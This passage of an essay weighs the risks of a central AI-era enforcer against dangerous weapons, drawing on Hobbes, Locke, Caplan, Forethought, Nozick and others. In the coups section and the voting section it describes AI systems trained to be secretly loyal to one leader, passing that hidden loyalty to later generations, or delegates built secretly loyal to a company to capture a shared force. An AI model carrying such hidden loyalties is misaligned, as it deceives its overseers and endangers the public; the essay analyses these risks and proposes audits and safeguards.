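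If delegates exchanged programs simultaneously, as in Tennenholtz's model, none would gain an advantage by going first. Outside the model, someone would have to stop anyone from making binding commitments before the exchange. Delegates could agree not to make binding threats and let each other check for them, but they would have to reach that agreement before the race to commit first began.

### People who never sign

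Delegates that could prove they would keep their promises could do much of an enforcer's work among willing parties. They could settle contracts, hold deposits, disarm at the same time and open their laboratories to each other. They could also make private punishment dependable. If every member of a group has a delegate already bound to help punish anyone who attacks another member, nobody can leave the risk to someone else. That would deter a calculating outsider, provided the members could tell who had attacked.

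These commitments bind only the people who sign them. Someone who wants to release a pathogen has no reason to promise not to, and others might refuse because they value their privacy or don't trust the chips. The about 130 million people born each year haven't agreed to anything either. Even one capable holdout could defeat a ban on making a pathogen with no cure.

The members could bind themselves to inspect and disarm everyone who stayed outside, but if they succeeded, they would be a central enforcer. Binding commitments might also make a central enforcer easier to create. Programs that cooperate only with programs that cooperate back could make Hobbes's covenant to create a sovereign reliable before there was a sovereign to enforce it. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that anyone who won't accept the majority's choice of sovereign remains in the state of war, where any man may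 destroy him without injustice.

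## The dangers of a central enforcer and the more limited alternatives

Some people would refuse to submit to Hobbes's sovereign because they feared him more than they feared each other, and Locke thought they were right. His *Second Treatise of Government* argues that people with no common judge are still in the state of nature. An absolute ruler recognizes no judge above him, so he and his subjects remain in that state with each other. The subjects are worse off than before because they have given up their power to resist. Locke compares them to people who escape from foxes by letting lions eat them, and he considers one man who commands 100,000 others a greater danger than 100,000 men acting separately.

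That last comparison is weaker for delegates, since any one of the 100,000 might be able to kill all the others. But Locke's main objection still applies. A central enforcer can punish everyone else without being punished itself, so people would depend on the goodwill of the most dangerous party.

### How a tyranny could last

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan worries about a tyranny that never ends. He writes that brutal governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power and used the rest to remake people. An enforcer that faced no threat to its power might therefore not become gentler.

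Such a regime survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. In a post for Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a regime can keep its future leaders loyal by cutting them off from the outside world, but that it then falls behind freer rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind. A superintelligence that kept carrying out the founder's orders after his death would remove the problem of succession.

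People also couldn't move away from a central enforcer. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that anyone harmed by a world government would have no other country to move to.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, says that to become permanent, a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. 80,000 Hours considers this difficult. But a successful central enforcer would already dominate the world and have no competitors left.

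### A ruler who needs nobody

Until now even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, they failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this limit in three ways:

1. **Singular loyalty.** A leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only him.
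2. **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company tells its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, until some of them control weapons.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

A central enforcer needs better capabilities than everyone else to do its job, so it would have exclusive access to them from the start. It could also become loyal to a single leader without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government under military pressure hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

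Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law, having independent groups audit them for hidden loyalties, and buying military systems from several suppliers. It says no single person should direct enough of these systems to stage a coup, and it advises against centralizing AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Felix would say that offense-dominant weapons make centralization necessary, so this advice doesn't settle the dispute.

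### Whether people need to be dangerous to have rights

In the LessWrong discussion of *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, the reader who answered Felix argues that ordinary people have political power because of their "threat-value", the harm they could do to the powerful. Being useful isn't enough, the reader says, because a slave in a diamond mine is useful but has no power. North Koreans, for example, can't threaten their own government the way it threatens foreign powers.

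Felix thinks people might live well even if a handful of rulers had all the power. Superintelligence could make everyone so productive that a ruler who cared only slightly about the public could afford to be generous. If the world economy grew to a hundred times its present size, paying all 8 billion people $50,000 a year would take less than 4 percent of it.

The reader replies that many people enjoy power over others, often more than they enjoy being kind. This is the stronger argument, because Felix's rulers could stop paying whenever they liked. Felix's safeguard is that rulers who care about the public could threaten the rest, but this works only while several rulers can hurt each other. If one of them won, the public would depend entirely on that ruler's kindness.

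The claim about threat-value is less convincing as an argument for leaving everyone with dangerous weapons. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research by Sam van Noort suggesting that industrial jobs helped democracy because they made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Only a large number of people acting together can carry out a general strike, whereas one angry person could release a germ on his neighbors.

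People might therefore keep their rights even if no individual could cause a catastrophe, as long as they could still resist together. Forethought expects AI to make strikes and civil disobedience much less effective, because a ruler could use it to replace the strikers. A society that gave an enforcer control of the deadliest weapons would need a new collective threat, such as the ability of many delegates acting together to shut the enforcer down.

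### Weighing devastation against tyranny

One way to compare the two dangers is to multiply the chance of each by how bad it would be. In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. In his chapter, he raises this to 25 percent if a single world government forms and lowers it to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries never falls.

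For the other danger, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed the same in every century, the cumulative risk would reach 84 percent over 1,000 years, according to *The Time of Perils* (2025). If an enforcer halved the risk in every century, the 1,000-year figure would be 58 percent. The table combines these numbers with Caplan's, counting extinction or collapse as a loss of 100.

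| How bad lasting tyranny would be | Expected loss without an enforcer | Expected loss with an enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84 | 71 |
| 100 | 84 | 83 |
| 200 | 84 | 108 |

On these numbers, an enforcer is worth having only if lasting tyranny would be no worse than extinction or collapse. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the danger lasted for only one century, an enforcer that halved it would lower the risk of extinction or collapse by about 8 percentage points but still add 25 points to the risk of tyranny. The enforcer would then be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than about a third as bad as extinction. A temporary enforcer would suit a temporary danger better, but somebody would have to make it give up its power.

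Preventing a recoverable disaster is a much weaker reason to risk permanent tyranny than preventing extinction. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths, from which humanity could recover. At today's birth rate, a thousand years of tyranny would affect roughly 138 billion people. If it took away only 1 percent of what made each life worth living, the total loss would be equivalent to about 1.4 billion lives, which is more than Bostrom's threshold.

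The calculation also treats the two dangers as separate, though each can lead to the other. Caplan thinks totalitarian governments are worse at foreseeing disasters, but in some ways better at handling those they take seriously. A disaster, or the fear of one, could also persuade people to accept a tyrant. Caplan admits that his figures involve guesswork, and nobody has good evidence about how much an enforcer would reduce the risk of extinction. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for deciding whether to create an enforcer.

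### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Outside the corridor is either a despotic Leviathan that crushes society or an absent Leviathan too weak to protect anyone. The corridor is narrow because officials and private groups both keep trying to gain power, and because new technology can suddenly give one of them an advantage.

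Bullock and colleagues think AI as capable as skilled people could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Cheap monitoring could let governments punish every minor offense. In 2022, for example, American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty intersections. Human drivers often do the same and police usually overlook it, but the software made every instance visible. In the other direction, people could use AI to hide their activities behind false identities and complicated finances, and billions of agents could produce more activity than regulators could follow.

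Samuel Hammond, one of the three, had already argued in essays for the Foundation for American Innovation that cheap, powerful AI could produce either outcome. He expects AI to spread faster through private companies than through governments, partly because constitutional limits on surveillance apply to officials but not to employers or landlords. He thinks governments would weaken and, once they saw AI as a threat to their authority, would be tempted to clamp down as totalitarian states do.

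In a speculative forecast, also for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond describes what might happen if the American government barely adapted. By the 2040s, private cities scan vehicles for contraband, test sewage for engineered germs and shoot down unauthorized drones. Few people travel outside them without private guards. Elsewhere, some countries have become police states and a few have stayed open by rebuilding their governments around AI.

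Some historical evidence supports the idea that easier monitoring enlarges the state. Hammond cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the American federal bureaucracy grew as railroads and telegraphs made distant officials easier to supervise. But the United States didn't become a despotism as a result, so better monitoring doesn't have to push a country out of the corridor.

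Delegates raise a harder problem. If a delegate can help one person build a weapon that kills millions, a state strong enough to stop every such person may also be too strong for the public to restrain. The alternatives below try to avoid this by dividing the enforcer's power or limiting what it controls.

### Competing protection agencies

David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) proposes replacing the police with private companies that people hire to protect them. When customers of different companies have a dispute, the companies would usually take it to an arbitrator they had agreed on in advance, because fighting is expensive. Delegates could do this work themselves or run the companies very cheaply.

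This arrangement could handle theft, fraud and most violence between people who want to prosper. It would be less effective against someone making a pathogen, who could avoid hiring an agency or choose one that didn't look into what its clients were doing. According to libertarianism.org's article on *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosophers Robert Nozick and Murray Rothbard agreed that respectable agencies could use force to suppress outlaw ones. Rothbard thought this could work without a state because no single agency would have a monopoly on force.

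Nozick expected a monopoly to develop anyway. Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2023) explains that agencies that always agreed would merge to save money, while those that often fought would merge to avoid the expense, unless one of them won. Customers would also leave an agency that kept losing and join the winner, making the winner stronger still. Nozick thought the result would be something very like a minimal state in each territory.

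Delegates might end up with a single agency for the whole world. *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia* objects that Nozick takes territorial boundaries for granted, even though people can come into conflict at any distance. A sheriff in Montana rarely has to deal with thieves in Peru, but a delegate in Peru could attack someone in Montana in seconds. Agencies would have fewer reasons to stay separate if their customers could all reach each other.

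Friedman thinks safety depends on having many agencies. Two or three agencies covering the United States might conspire to rule it, but if there were 10,000, customers could hire others to protect them from any group that tried. The economist Tyler Cowen doubted this in *Law as a Public Good* (1992). He argued that if agencies can work together to punish one that breaks the peace, they can also punish one that charges lower prices or takes their customers, so the network that replaced the state could become a cartel and then a government.

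Caplan and Edward Stringham replied in 2003 that keeping the peace and running a cartel are different problems. An agency benefits from following the rules that every other agency follows, much as a bank benefits from joining a shared payment network. But each member of a cartel gains by secretly undercutting the others, so cartels tend to collapse. This reply is good for ordinary companies but weaker for delegates that can bind themselves with code, because the commitments that keep them from breaking the peace could also keep them from leaving the cartel.

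### Control of a few chokepoints

An authority could control something that every dangerous project needs, such as made-to-order DNA or the large computing clusters that train advanced AI, without monitoring what people do at home. It might not have to be a world government. *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems* argues that a few major powers can deal with many global problems together. The countries that emit most of the world's greenhouse gases, for instance, could cut emissions sharply even if smaller countries did nothing. The same approach could work for advanced chips as long as only a few countries can make them.

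Chokepoints are most useful against attackers who can't make the controlled item themselves. They don't stop someone who already has it, and they do little about ordinary crime or attacks with common materials.

They also don't last. Bullock and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 24 in eight years, even if chips got no faster. Inspectors who began with a few huge data centers would eventually have to visit small offices. They could give up or keep expanding their inspections, and the danger of the technology would give officials a strong argument for expanding.

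Whoever controls a chokepoint can also use it for other purposes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began using records from SWIFT, the messaging network behind most international bank payments, to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions over Iran's nuclear program. A government that controlled computing power could similarly cut off a rival country, a competing company or a political movement whose delegates it disliked.

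### Enforcement by vote

Delegates could also share control of the enforcer. They might jointly own a force of robots and inspectors that acted only when enough of them approved, with the control key divided so that no small group could use it. They could vote within seconds of finding a suspicious laboratory. This would work against lone attackers and small conspiracies, as long as somebody noticed them in time.

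The number of votes needed determines which kind of abuse is easier.

| Votes needed to act | Share of delegates that could misuse the force | Share that could protect a guilty member |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Just over 90% |
| Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Just over one-third |
| 90% | 90% | Just over 10% |

A small faction could turn the force on its enemies if the voting threshold were low, or shield its friends if it were high. A two-thirds rule may be a reasonable compromise, but only if delegates vote independently. If one company built 40 percent of the delegates to be secretly loyal to it, it could block any action against itself. Two companies that controlled 70 percent between them in this way could take over the force.

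Dividing the enforcer's force might help prevent a coup. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other troops stayed out of the way, so five separate forces with different suppliers would be safer than one only if the other four were ready to resist when one rebelled.

A majority could also use the force against an unpopular minority, even if nobody rigged the vote. And because voting would be so easy, delegates might start using the force to collect debts or settle quarrels. Requiring a larger majority to add new powers than to use existing ones would slow this down. The members could still vote to abolish that requirement, so abolishing it would have to take at least as large a majority.

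### A short list of weapons

The narrowest enforcer would act only against a short list of weapons that have no adequate defense, as in Krier's ban on recipes for ruin. But it would offer no protection against weapons missing from the list, including any that nobody had foreseen.

A short list of restrictions can stay short. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lists chemicals that governments must declare and let inspectors check. Its members didn't change the lists until 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents after an attack in the English city of Salisbury. But the convention's inspectors have no army. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. An organization that can't stop a government also can't take over as one, so its restraint is weak evidence about what a much stronger enforcer would do.

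Fear could quickly lengthen the list. Hammond writes in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that the United States kept many of its post-September 11 security measures after the fear of terrorism had faded, and turned some of them to domestic threats. An enforcer would have more opportunities to adopt and keep such measures, because delegates would keep inventing things that could be weapons.

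Secrecy would make the list hard to supervise. Publishing exact descriptions of forbidden germs would help people who wanted to make them, but if the enforcer kept the descriptions secret, the public couldn't tell whether it was also searching for evidence of political opposition. A panel of delegates working for rival groups could examine the list in private. Bullock and colleagues also mention methods that let people reveal one fact about their data without showing the rest. With these, a delegate might be able to prove that it wasn't designing a listed germ without revealing what it was working on.

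A list of permitted actions doesn't remove an enforcer's power to do other things. An authority able to enter any laboratory on earth could also enter a newspaper's office. Dividing its functions among separate bodies would make such abuse harder. Unarmed inspectors could look for weapons, a court could decide whether they had found any, and a force controlled by vote could act only after the court ruled. Each of these bodies could still be corrupt, but a would-be tyrant would need control of all three.

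The enforcer's powers could also expire every few years unless the delegates voted to renew them. This would limit the enforcer only if the delegates could make it obey a vote against renewal. They couldn't do that if its weapons let a small force defeat everyone else.
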